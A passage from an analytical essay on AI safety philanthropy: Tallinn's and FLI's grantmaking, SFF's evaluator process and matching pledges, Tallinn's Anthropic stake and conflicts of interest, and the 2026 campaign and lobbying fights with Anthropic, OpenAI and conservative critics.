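Opponents of a ban add that it could make things worse. Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball debated a ban in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, including the danger of one country stopping alone. If the United States banned superintelligence and China did not, the ban might only change who built it. American safety researchers would then be working in a country that was no longer building it.

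Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposes a way round this, described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would agree to prohibit very rapid progress from automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. Developers would publish what happens in the data centres used to train the most advanced models, including their safety methods, and several companies in several countries could reach similar capabilities. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy chips that the other had acquired under it, possibly with built-in kill switches. The agreement would both slow AI and speed up safety research. It would also require technical work before signing, because neither government would trust an agreement it could not verify.

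Tallinn's grants fit this mixture better than a simple preference for a halt. SFF has recommended $3.3 million from him for the AI Futures Project over two years. In 2026, two projects at Convergent Research, a charity that hosts new research organisations, were due to receive $4.8 million from him, nearly five times the amount for PauseAI Global. He also funds hardware that could help verify an agreement. FLI has shifted much further towards political action, although it still funds some research.

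The argument that advocacy is neglected justifies spending more on it than donors did a few years ago. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a campaign raises the chance of a treaty, so the argument does not justify moving most of the money there.

### A coalition wider than the experts

AI development sped up even after scientists and company leaders warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. FLI concluded that it needed allies with voters behind them, and it states this strategy openly in its calls for proposals and advertising campaign. Legislators listen to organised voters, many of whom already have complaints about AI. Unions worry about jobs, churches about human dignity, and parents' groups about chatbots. FLI hopes that people who join for these reasons will also press for a ban on superintelligence.

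Tallinn has said less about this. He told Hsu that the 2025 statement on superintelligence was about wide agreement in society and among scientists. When Hsu asked whether ordinary people should protest in the streets about the concentration of power in AI, Tallinn said it was very important to show that "the current direction is not okay". He endorsed public pressure there, but not an alliance with churches or conservatives. SFF's $295,000 recommendation for the Institute for Family Studies came through evaluators, so it is only weak evidence of his own view.

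The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts that lasting change often needs agreement across political parties, but it does not ask its evaluators for such agreement. It gives people who strongly value freedom or fairness their own tracks, whereas FLI asks both sides to sign the same declaration.

A broad coalition may neglect the risk of extinction. If Congress protected children from harmful chatbots, parents' groups could reasonably stop campaigning. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute has already supported FLI's five headings without mentioning superintelligence. FLI can also lose its most committed supporters if it softens its message. Dickens says he doesn't want to fund groups that seem vague about extinction risk and prefers those that clearly prioritize it.

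FLI can reply that laws passed for other reasons may make a halt easier later. Dickens accepts this, despite his doubts about mild regulation. Whistleblower protections would expose dangerous conduct, and a system for monitoring computing power would make it easier to shut down AI projects in an emergency. But the benefit depends on which laws pass first. Requiring companies to test models before release gives regulators staff, technical knowledge and access to the companies, while requiring labels on AI-generated pictures gives them no practice in finding a secret training run. If FLI's partners win labels and child-safety rules and then lose interest, the coalition will have achieved something worthwhile but done little about the danger Aguirre and Tallinn fear most.

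### Buterin's objection to the political turn

In March 2026, just over a week after FLI released its declaration, Vitalik Buterin wrote on X that his 2021 gift did not mean he agreed with FLI's present strategy. PANews' *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026) presents the post as a clarification, which is more accurate than Blockonomi's headline, *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws Support From Future of Life Institute*, because he could not take the money back.

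FLI had won Vitalik Buterin over with a roadmap for biological, nuclear and AI risks and what he called "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives". Epistemics here means how well people can work out what is true. He wrote that FLI had since moved to cultural and political action. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* gives the fullest account of his post.

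The grant records partly support his account. FLI's early grants for news tools and research on nuclear war match the roadmap, and its later turn to public campaigning does not. But FLI was still paying for university research on nuclear war in 2024, so it had not abandoned the older work entirely.

Buterin's main worry is that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" can easily have unintended results and provoke a backlash. It may also solve a problem in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody planned it that way. His example is rules that require AI models or DNA-making machines to refuse dangerous requests. People can get round such guardrails fairly easily, and a government that sees them failing may go further and ban open-source systems, which anyone can download and change, or let one approved company take over AI development. Such policies,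 he wrote, "make the rest of the world your enemy". According to Blockonomi, he also warned that AI safety would lose legitimacy if people came to associate it with rivalry between countries.

He would rather strengthen society's defences so that it can survive when many people have powerful technology. His examples include better cybersecurity, computers that users can verify are trustworthy, and systems that detect pandemics early. He recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems for privacy and cybersecurity, almost as much as FLI spent in 2025.

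Buterin had already taken this position in a 10,000-word essay on technology, in which he argued for speeding up defensive inventions in particular (Roberts, 2023). In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, a talk from the same month as his post about FLI, Buterin (2026) objects to a future of identical giant data centres that do everything for people. He wants AI to be a "bicycle for the mind", a tool that extends what its user can do.

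According to Buterin, FLI replies that the situation has changed since 2021, that artificial general intelligence is now close enough to require a different approach, and that somebody has to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. Aguirre gave a similar reason in his interview about FLI's advertisements, saying that there was a year or two left and that only the government could change course.

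That explains why FLI went into politics, but it does not answer the charge that the results may be authoritarian or fragile. FLI's other work partly answers it. Its declaration opposes concentrated power, and FLI offered $4 million for projects to counter such concentration. The declaration does not call for a single approved company. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would still require a government to know who has large numbers of chips and what they are doing with them. Tegmark's "FDA for AI" carries a different risk, because large companies can usually afford an approval process better than small ones. Campaigners also cannot control what legislators do with the public anger they help to create.

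Buterin's alternative also has a limit: defensive technology might delay the kind of AI that Tallinn describes, or reduce the damage, but it is much less likely to control it. Tallinn describes AI that becomes better than people at nearly everything, including finding weaknesses in their defences. Some defences are useful whatever the source of the threat. Early detection of a pandemic protects people whether a human or an AI started it, and secure computers are harder for anyone to break into.

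The two approaches are compatible, and Tallinn already pays for both. In 2025 SFF recommended $754,000 of his money for SecureBio, which works on early detection of pandemics, and $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Buterin favours work like SecureBio's, but SecureDNA's screening is close to the guardrails he considers weak. In 2026 Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were together due to give about $1.2 million to Trustless TEE, a secure hardware project. Buterin and Aguirre both want AI that people use as a tool. They disagree mainly over whether a government strong enough to prevent superintelligence would be safe.

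### Twelve evaluators instead of one plan

FLI can put its staff, grantees and advertising behind a single demand. Tallinn's S-Process makes this difficult because one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2021-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*, 2020).

This makes sense if nobody knows which approach will work and the best projects look odd to most people. If each of twelve evaluators independently has a 20% chance of recognising the value of an unusual project, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. If at least seven of the twelve had to recognise it, the chance would be about 0.4%.

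The same rule lets mistakes through. If each of twelve evaluators independently has a 5% chance of falling for a project that would do harm, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. That is acceptable when a bad grant only wastes money, but a clumsy campaign could turn a political party against AI regulation for years. Tallinn has written that uncertainty over whether a project helps or harms is a recurring topic in SFF's rounds. He can cut any grant himself, but if he did so often, his judgement would replace the evaluators'.

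The calculation also depends on evaluators making different mistakes, and Zvi's essay gives reasons to doubt that they do. In 2024 each evaluator had well over 100 applications to consider, three or four three-hour group meetings, and roughly $1 million depending on their decisions. Zvi compared the work to "blitz chess". He read most applications once, checked selected documents, and seldom spent more than an hour on the phone with even the strongest candidates. He felt most confident when somebody he trusted vouched for a project or when he could verify an important achievement himself. He admitted that this favours insiders and that he had probably not corrected for it enough. If several evaluators trust the same people, they will tend to miss the same outsiders.

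Applicants adapt as well. After his first round, in 2021, he wrote that the S-Process rewarded large requests and tidy stories with links to credible people. In 2024 he received many applications of that kind, and he marked down requests that seemed too large for the organisation. The software had also improved. An evaluator could now give a group's first $100,000 a very high value and anything beyond it almost none, so a large request helped the applicant less than before.

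He wrote that an applicant mainly needs "a champion or champions" because the evaluators take turns giving out money. He thought METR, which tests advanced AI models, was doing excellent work but could raise money elsewhere, so he kept most of his share for groups with fewer options.

Because evaluators were split into tracks, one evaluator on the Freedom Track could discuss applications with only two other people, which made it hard to share out the work. The split probably made the tracks' judgements more independent, though. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, 33 of the 88 recipients received money from only one of the three tracks, leaving aside the simulated evaluator, and nine from all three. The 33 were mostly small recipients and together received 16% of the money. The tracks often backed the same group but disagreed sharply over how much it should get, as they did over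 MIRI.

Tallinn's influence limits how far this disagreement can go. He helps to choose the evaluators and decides how much money each one directs. He described Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was on the Main Track in 2025, to Hsu as a friend. Nathan Labenz, also on that track, had interviewed him on stage at a conference in 2018. Three of the nine evaluators named in 2025 (Nell Watson, Irene Solaiman and Mowshowitz) also appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) list for the 2024 round. Familiar evaluators are easier to trust and quicker to train, but they bring fewer new ideas. The theme rounds of 2026 are one attempt to widen the field. SFF picked their evaluators for relevant expertise and wanted to reach kinds of organisation that it had not funded before.

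The S-Process has probably spread Tallinn's money across a wider range of projects than a small staff with one strategy would have. MIRI's 2025 grant and PauseAI Global's 2026 grant show that groups with strong critics can get funded. Nobody can yet say whether this variety has produced better results, because that would require knowing what the rejected projects would have done.

### Matching pledges and independence

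A group with one large funder can lose most of its income when that funder changes its mind, as PauseAI US nearly did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges to reduce this danger. It lists three aims: to diversify the set of funders, to encourage donors who want to give more, and to make recipients more independent and better at raising money. Tallinn called the scheme an experiment and stressed that applicants could ignore it.

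They can ignore it, but doing so puts them at a disadvantage because the software favours applicants that accept a pledge. MIRI may have benefited from this. In 2024 Zvi thought that MIRI deserved support but needed more than he could give, and that other donors could easily see the value of its cause. A year later the Freedom Track, on which he again served, provided nearly all of MIRI's much larger recommendation. The pledge could explain part of the change, but so could new plans at MIRI or the views of the track's other two members.

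How much independence a pledge brings depends heavily on its rate. If Tallinn adds r dollars for each outside dollar, his share of the combined sum is r/(1 + r):

| Tallinn adds, per outside dollar | His share of the combined money |
|---|---|
| $0.25 | 20% |
| $1 | 50% |
| $3 | 75% |

A group that chooses a match of three dollars for each outside dollar still relies on Tallinn for most of the money. A 25-cent match would make the group far more independent, but it would have to raise much more outside money to claim the full pledge.

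Moskovitz has joined Tallinn as a second funder, and 22 projects in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list have both a matching pledge from Tallinn and a grant from Moskovitz. Tallinn's pledges to them total $4.5 million, half the matching money in the round. If SFF counts Moskovitz's grants as outside donations, some of these projects could claim their pledges without finding a new donor. Having two rich funders would be safer for them than having one, but both funders would be relying on the same evaluators.

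Other donors may also rely on the evaluators' judgments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it publishes how it would have spent more money so that others can fund what Tallinn did not. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Zvi recommends charities to the public, drawing partly on what he learned as an evaluator. Sharing these judgments brings in new money and saves small donors a great deal of work, but a group the evaluators dislike may lose several sources of income at once.

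Dickens's giving is a small example of how a donor can use this information and still decide independently. He trusts SFF more than any other grantmaker and told his readers about the pledges for MIRI and Palisade, two groups he thinks highly of. But his first choice in 2025 was PauseAI US, which had no pledge.

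## Conflict-of-interest disclosures and investigations by opponents

Jaan Tallinn reportedly owns about $18 billion of shares in Anthropic, and he funds groups that want to stop Anthropic from training new models. FLI, where he is a director, refuses money from Anthropic and all other AI companies. Opponents have still looked for an AI company backing FLI and its allies. OpenAI suspected Elon Musk, who owns a rival, while the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, blamed Anthropic.

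### FLI's rules on donors and directors

The Future of Life Institute accepts no donations from governments, large technology companies, or companies trying to build AGI, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It says that Vitalik Buterin, its largest donor, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It also says that no past or present donor influences its positions except Tallinn, who votes as one of its five directors.

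Events support what FLI says about Buterin. He publicly objected to its political campaigning in March 2026, but FLI still held its largest political event that September.

The rule on AI companies allows donations from people who own shares in them, such as Tallinn, and would also seem to allow a personal gift from an Anthropic employee. It covers donations but not investments. The Lightcone Foundation, which holds FLI's reserve, had $129.5 million in publicly traded securities at the end of 2022. If some of that is in broad American index funds, the reserve already includes shares in Microsoft and Alphabet. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*), and funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares. A small holding of this kind is unlikely to affect what FLI campaigns for.

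FLI publishes its conflict-of-interest policy as a separate document. Its finance page says only that the board adopted the policy to help protect against conflicts, and that the policy applies to Tallinn as it does to every other director. Most charities' policies require directors to declare a financial interest in any transaction the charity is considering and to abstain from voting on it. Such policies are meant for cases like FLI's $8.3 million in grants to the Improve the News Foundation, which Max Tegmark founded.

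FLI calls for a ban on superintelligence, and a successful campaign could change the value of Tallinn's Anthropic shares by billions of dollars. The campaign doesn't involve buying anything from him or Anthropic, so if FLI's policy follows the usual pattern and covers only transactions, he is free to vote on the demand for a ban.

### Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

Tallinn's most important AI investment today is Anthropic, since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021 while raising money for the new company, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in total.

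Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record for any company. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) gives $18 billion as the reported value of Tallinn's stake.

The $18 billion figure is a press estimate, but other investors' holdings allow a rough check. InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026) values the venture firm Sound Ventures' 0.5% stake at about $8.75 billion at the end of the first day's trading. At that price, $18 billion is slightly more than 1% of Anthropic. The shares then fell, and Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.6 trillion at the end of its first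 week, which would make a 1% stake worth $16 billion. A lead investor from 2021 could plausibly still own about 1% after later rounds diluted his share.

Tallinn made $51 million in grants in 2024, less than 0.3% of his $18 billion stake in Anthropic. A 1% move in Anthropic's share price changes his wealth by about $180 million, more than three times what he gave away that year.

Tallinn's Anthropic stake probably paid for little of his giving before the company's listing. He kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency in 2020, and he tied his five-year pledge to the price of ether. Anthropic shares were hard to sell while the company was private, though he may have sold some in private deals. Early investors usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell freely. From 2027, his Anthropic shares could easily become the main source of money for his grants, which would give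 the groups he supports an indirect interest in the share price.

In early December 2026, about two weeks after the listing, Tallinn told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under their control. He objected to companies using AI to build more AI, saying "that process needs to stop". He said companies could keep using their current models during a moratorium. Dina reports that he also called the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models a step in the right direction.

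### Whether the stake biases his grants

Tallinn could be biased without being dishonest. He may sincerely believe that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and therefore prefer rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than they can. He also has a respectable reason to want the company to do well, since a rising share price would let him give far more to AI safety.

Even a moratorium might benefit an Anthropic shareholder. If companies had to stop training but could still sell their current models, those with the best models would keep their customers and save the cost of building the next generation, and new competitors could not catch up. The BBC noted in its report on the interview that some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead.

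But much of Anthropic's $1.6 trillion valuation reflects what investors expect later models to earn, so a long halt would probably cost Tallinn billions. He had also been concerned about AI for more than ten years before he invested in Anthropic. He was reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays by 2008, and helped found two organisations concerned with the danger before Anthropic existed.

The most obvious evidence in Tallinn's favour, his support for Anthropic's critics, is weaker than it looks. The $1,017,000 recommended for PauseAI Global in 2026 is less than 0.01% of $18 billion. An investor who expected the campaign to fail could spend that much on a good reputation at almost no risk. In addition, SFF's evaluators proposed the grant, although Tallinn could have cut it.

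Tallinn's public support for government action against Anthropic is better evidence, because officials may listen when a major shareholder asks them to restrain a company he partly owns. His statements and grants do not look like those of an investor protecting his shares. Subtler effects of his investment are harder to rule out, such as a tendency to trust Anthropic's staff or to see OpenAI as the greater danger.

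### SFF evaluators with ties to applicants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because some of the people who evaluate applications lead organisations that apply. In its announcement of the 2025 round, SFF lists the evaluators who agreed to be named but gives no rule for when they must recuse themselves.

MIRI's two leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were on the Main Track, which supplied $46,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. Even if they were responsible for all of it, they directed less than 3% of the total.

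They may also have influenced the result through the evaluators' discussions, because evaluators paid little attention to the boundaries between tracks in 2025. The three Freedom Track evaluators together provided the rest of MIRI's money. One of them is anonymous, as are two Main Track evaluators, so outsiders cannot check whether the anonymous evaluators have ties to MIRI or any other recipient.

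MIRI was also connected with a second grant, which the total for MIRI alone leaves out. SFF recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, half of which was to go through MIRI as the receiving charity. The Main Track contributed $251,000, more than five times what it gave MIRI itself. The programme may well have deserved the money, and MIRI benefits much less from acting as a receiving charity than from a grant of its own.

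SFF allows evaluators to publish their own valuations if they protect the anonymity of colleagues who asked for it and the privacy of applicants. Soares or Bourgon could therefore disclose how they valued MIRI. SFF also lets evaluators and Tallinn talk freely outside the formal process, and lets him make grants that the process did not endorse. This makes a strict recusal rule less useful, since an evaluator who abstained in the meetings could still recommend their own organisation to him privately.

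MIRI depends less on Tallinn now than it did when SFF made the recommendation. In its December 2025 fundraiser, it raised $1.8 million from small donors and claimed $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) also reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Tallinn's contribution through SFF is about a tenth of the $16.3 million total.

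### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter against the company. The letter accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

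The center made three specific charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, summarises. It accused Anthropic of:

- presenting recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it
- dropping its commitments to pause on its own from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, in February
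- lobbying to weaken AI safety bills

FLI seems to have contributed only signatures. Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, who runs FLI's work with governments, signed under their FLI titles. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center for AI Safety. Tallinn is not among the roughly 100 people listed when the statement appeared. He may disagree with it or have thought it unwise for a large shareholder to attack a company the day before its shares went on sale.

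The three FLI signatures are good evidence that Tallinn's seat on the board does not stop FLI's leaders from criticising Anthropic. Several heads of organisations that he funds signed as well:

| Signatory | Organisation | Recommended from Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | MIRI | $1,607,000 in 2025 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | $289,000 in 2025, plus $772,000 for its Action Fund |
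| Maxime Fournes | PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 in 2026 |
| Tristan Harris | Center for Humane Technology | $468,000 in 2025 |
| Tyler Johnston | The Midas Project | A small grant in 2024 |

Tallinn's money therefore helped support the organisation that led a campaign against his own company. Besides signing, Soares published an essay on the day of the listing, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), under his forum username. AI companies often defend themselves by arguing that nobody can stop the race and that they can at least run it more safely than others. Soares replies that a company that takes on this responsibility must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that force it to race.

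Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has said that some people who agreed with the statement did not sign it because they feared losing relationships or funding. This is hard to check, since anyone who didn't sign for that reason would be reluctant to admit it. The signatures in the table don't disprove it, because they come from people who were not deterred. The heads of several other groups with large grants from Tallinn, including the AI Futures Project and Palisade Research, were not on the first list. But some of them may be among the more than 1,000 people who had signed by 24 November, and others may have disagreed with the wording.

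The fear is understandable even if Tallinn has never punished a critic, because much larger sums may soon come from people at Anthropic. InternetUA reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Those shares were worth a little over $160 billion at the end of the first day, so about $130 billion would go to charity. Many of the company's 5,300 employees also became rich, and observers expect some of their money to go to the effective altruism movement, which already supports much work on AI safety. Groups that want some of this money have a reason to be careful what they say about Anthropic. FLI has enough in reserve to ignore that for now, but PauseAI UK has only a few months' money left.

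Some signatories have their own business interests. Igor Babuschkin runs the AI company River AI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and heads the technology company Extropic. Their support makes the coalition unusually broad, but they may object more to Anthropic's power or its influence on regulation than to the dangers of its models, so their signatures are poor evidence of support for a halt.

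### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its court case with Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI paid for the investigation as part of its legal defence.

At least seven nonprofits received one, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). FLI is on the partial list in The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, and other reports supply the remaining names. Most of the seven have some connection with FLI or Tallinn:

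| Recipient of a subpoena | Known connection |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn is a director |
| Encode | Grants from FLI and SFF |
| The Midas Project | A small SFF recommendation in 2024 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | $150,000 recommended by SFF in 2025 |
| Ekō | Later collected signatures for FLI's declaration |
| San Francisco Foundation | No grant on the FLI or SFF lists |
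| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | No grant on the FLI or SFF lists |

The San Francisco Foundation, a local charity, has the same initials as the Survival and Flourishing Fund but is unrelated to it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a way to find conflicts of interest and links to competitors. He said Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, and that having a sheriff deliver the documents was normal. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported, and said the company had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*).

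OpenAI had some reason to ask about Encode's ties to Musk. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case as an outside party and had received money from FLI, which lists Musk as an adviser, according to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Musk had also given FLI its first large donation.

FLI's accounts make it very unlikely that Musk's money reached Encode through FLI. FLI had only $2.4 million in net assets at the start of 2021, before Buterin's gift. From 2022 to 2024, all donors other than Lightcone gave it about $730,000. Musk cannot have given more than that directly, and nothing suggests that he gave any of it. These figures would not show a gift from Musk to Lightcone, whose public returns leave out donors' names. A much narrower subpoena than the one issued could have settled whether he made such a gift.

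Besides lists of donors, OpenAI demanded The Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that it had never spoken to Musk or taken money from him and would have told OpenAI so if asked. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas in early August, one for Encode and one addressed to him personally. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life, in an account that Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*.

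The demands also took up the recipients' money and time. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports Johnston's statement that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news coverage of the case. He suggested that making a group uninsurable could silence it as effectively as intimidation. Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended this, but a small group may reasonably hesitate to criticise a company that can do it so much damage, even unintentionally. FLI has lawyers and a large reserve, so it can bear such costs far more easily than most of its grantees.

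### The Bull Moose Project's report

In late April 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, released *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report on the donors behind AI safety. The report presents FLI and the Center for AI Safety as parts of a network run by effective altruist donors and "the people behind Anthropic". The group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, says these donors have spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. He puts their political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

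Buzzetti does not name a funder for the report. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that his group shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. It also places the group on OpenAI's side in an AI policy contest with Anthropic in which both companies or their leaders have financed political groups. The post gives no evidence that OpenAI or anyone connected with it paid for the report.

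The report is right that a few donors provide much of the money for AI safety. FLI gets almost all its income from a single source, and Tallinn was the only funder of SFF's 2025 round. Buzzetti also correctly predicted that Anthropic's founders would bring very large sums to charity. His estimate of $37.8 billion was too low, since their promised shares alone were worth more than three times that by the end of the first day of trading.

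The $43 billion headline figure is misleading because about 86% of it was money that donors had promised but not yet given, and they could still direct it to almost any cause. Political giving made up only about a tenth of the $5.9 billion already spent. But the Bull Moose Project claimed in a press release that the organisations had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". That would be true only if every charitable grant in the total counted as left-wing, whatever its purpose.

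Newspaper coverage added another mistake. Lydia Moynihan of the *New York Post*, quoted in the Pixel Envy post, described the $611 million as donations to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations such as FLI, whereas Buzzetti had described it as political giving. FLI is a 501(c)(3), so it may not support candidates, and gifts to it are not campaign donations.

FLI does not fit the report's account well. It refuses Anthropic's money, and most of what it spends comes from Buterin's cryptocurrency, although the press release describes the groups as "Backed by Anthropic". Three of its leaders later signed the MisAnthropic Statement. FLI is also not obviously a Democratic organisation, since it has funded the Institute for Family Studies, worked with Florida's Republican governor and given Steve Bannon a platform.

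Tallinn is the strongest link between FLI and Anthropic. He owns shares in Anthropic, is a voting member of FLI's board and has given FLI money. Buzzetti's summary names Moskovitz, Reid Hoffman, Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried as the network's main funders but does not mention Tallinn.

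## Polls, experiments and rival spending: what the money can be shown to have changed

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but FLI and Tallinn probably did little to cause that view. They also seem to have paid for little of the roughly $48 million that people who want to regulate AI spent on the 2026 US elections. Their budgets are small compared with that of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In August 2026 alone, it committed more than four times as much to AI safety as FLI spent and SFF distributed in all of 2025.

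### Compared with other donors

Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mostly fund, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The total of over $1 billion in Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) is for 2025 and covers all of Coefficient's causes, including global health.

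The table combines these figures with estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* and the amounts already given for FLI and Tallinn.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351–400 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| FLI, all spending | $46 million | — |
| Tallinn, through SFF's yearly round | $35 million | $34 million (Main Round only) |
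| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

The bulletin leaves FLI out, perhaps because most of its readers are looking for funding and FLI takes no unsolicited requests. FLI's $26.7 million in grants would have put it fifth among the funders listed for 2025. Its grants had nearly quadrupled in a year. FLI's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* lists $7.3 million in grants to charities for 2024, about $1 million less than the figure on its website.

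FLI's spending and Tallinn's SFF round together came to about $81 million in 2025, a little under a quarter of what Coefficient committed. This comparison overstates Coefficient's lead, because its commitments can cover several years, while FLI's figure is money spent within twelve months. Coefficient's account of recent grants, for example, includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. But Coefficient is growing so fast that this difference hardly matters. A single grant of $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation, Resolution, is about twice the combined $81 million.

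Advocacy spending alone is harder to compare. Identifiable advocacy in FLI's grants, FLI's media spending and SFF's list totals $11 million to $23 million for 2025, depending on how broadly one defines advocacy. The true total could be higher, since about half of FLI's grants remain unexplained.

Coefficient publishes no total for advocacy, and its $351 million may leave out all of its policy work. A list of grants from around February 2025, when it was still Open Philanthropy, gives amounts for 24 grants, totaling $27.9 million. The list labels two of them as advocacy, $2.32 million for Global Shield and $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy, which together make up about a tenth of the total. Two grants are far too few to justify applying that share to the $351 million, which would give about $35 million, and both groups work on global catastrophes in general. Much of the rest of the $27.9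 million went to policy institutes, including $3.4 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Coefficient may well spend more than FLI and Tallinn on influencing policy, broadly defined.

FLI and Tallinn are leading funders in the narrower field of campaigns aimed at the general public and groups that demand a halt. Few other large donors paid for such work before 2026. But the lead is shrinking even there. Moskovitz's recent $10 million gift to MIRI is larger than the $9.1 million that SFF recommended for all nine advocacy groups on its 2025 list.

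### Lobbying in three capitals

FLI employs the law firm Dentons to lobby in Washington. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying filings, puts the total at about $450,000 through March 2026. Even if FLI had spent it all in one year, that would be less than half of the $1 million that the expenditure test allows a charity of its size. But disclosure law and tax law define lobbying differently, and Dentons' filings may not cover FLI's own staff time.

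Technology companies with major AI operations spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*. That is over 200 times FLI's total, which covers more than a year. The companies also lobby about taxes, trade and competition law, so the gap on AI alone is smaller, but even if only a tenth of their spending went to AI, it would be more than 20 times FLI's total. IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, has boasted that his colleagues "simply outmaneuvered" the AI safety lobby, which he said had fewer ties in Washington.

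There is no comparable figure for Brussels, because since September 2021 the European Union has not required organisations that call themselves non-commercial to declare a lobbying budget. They still report large contributions, which partly show FLI's role. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* shows that FLI gave this policy group €365,000 in 2023, or 18% of the group's budget. SFF listed a $365,000 grant from FLI to the same group that year, so the two entries probably record the same payment in different currencies.

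According to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, FLI registered in January 2022 and reported spending between €20,001 and €30,000 that year. FLI declined to provide some other details. That sum would cover part of one employee's salary and make FLI a very small lobbyist by Berlin's standards.

### Election money on both sides

Leading the Future is a super PAC network that AI executives and investors launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. It has raised more than $140 million in contributions and pledges, three times FLI's total spending in 2025. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

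By 26 October 2026, the network had spent only $34.8 million on campaigns. Almost a quarter of that went on opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety law called the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Some people who work on AI policy in Washington believed the network wanted to make an example of him. If so, the unspent money mattered as well, because politicians who see what happened to Bores may avoid the subject even if nobody runs an advertisement against them.

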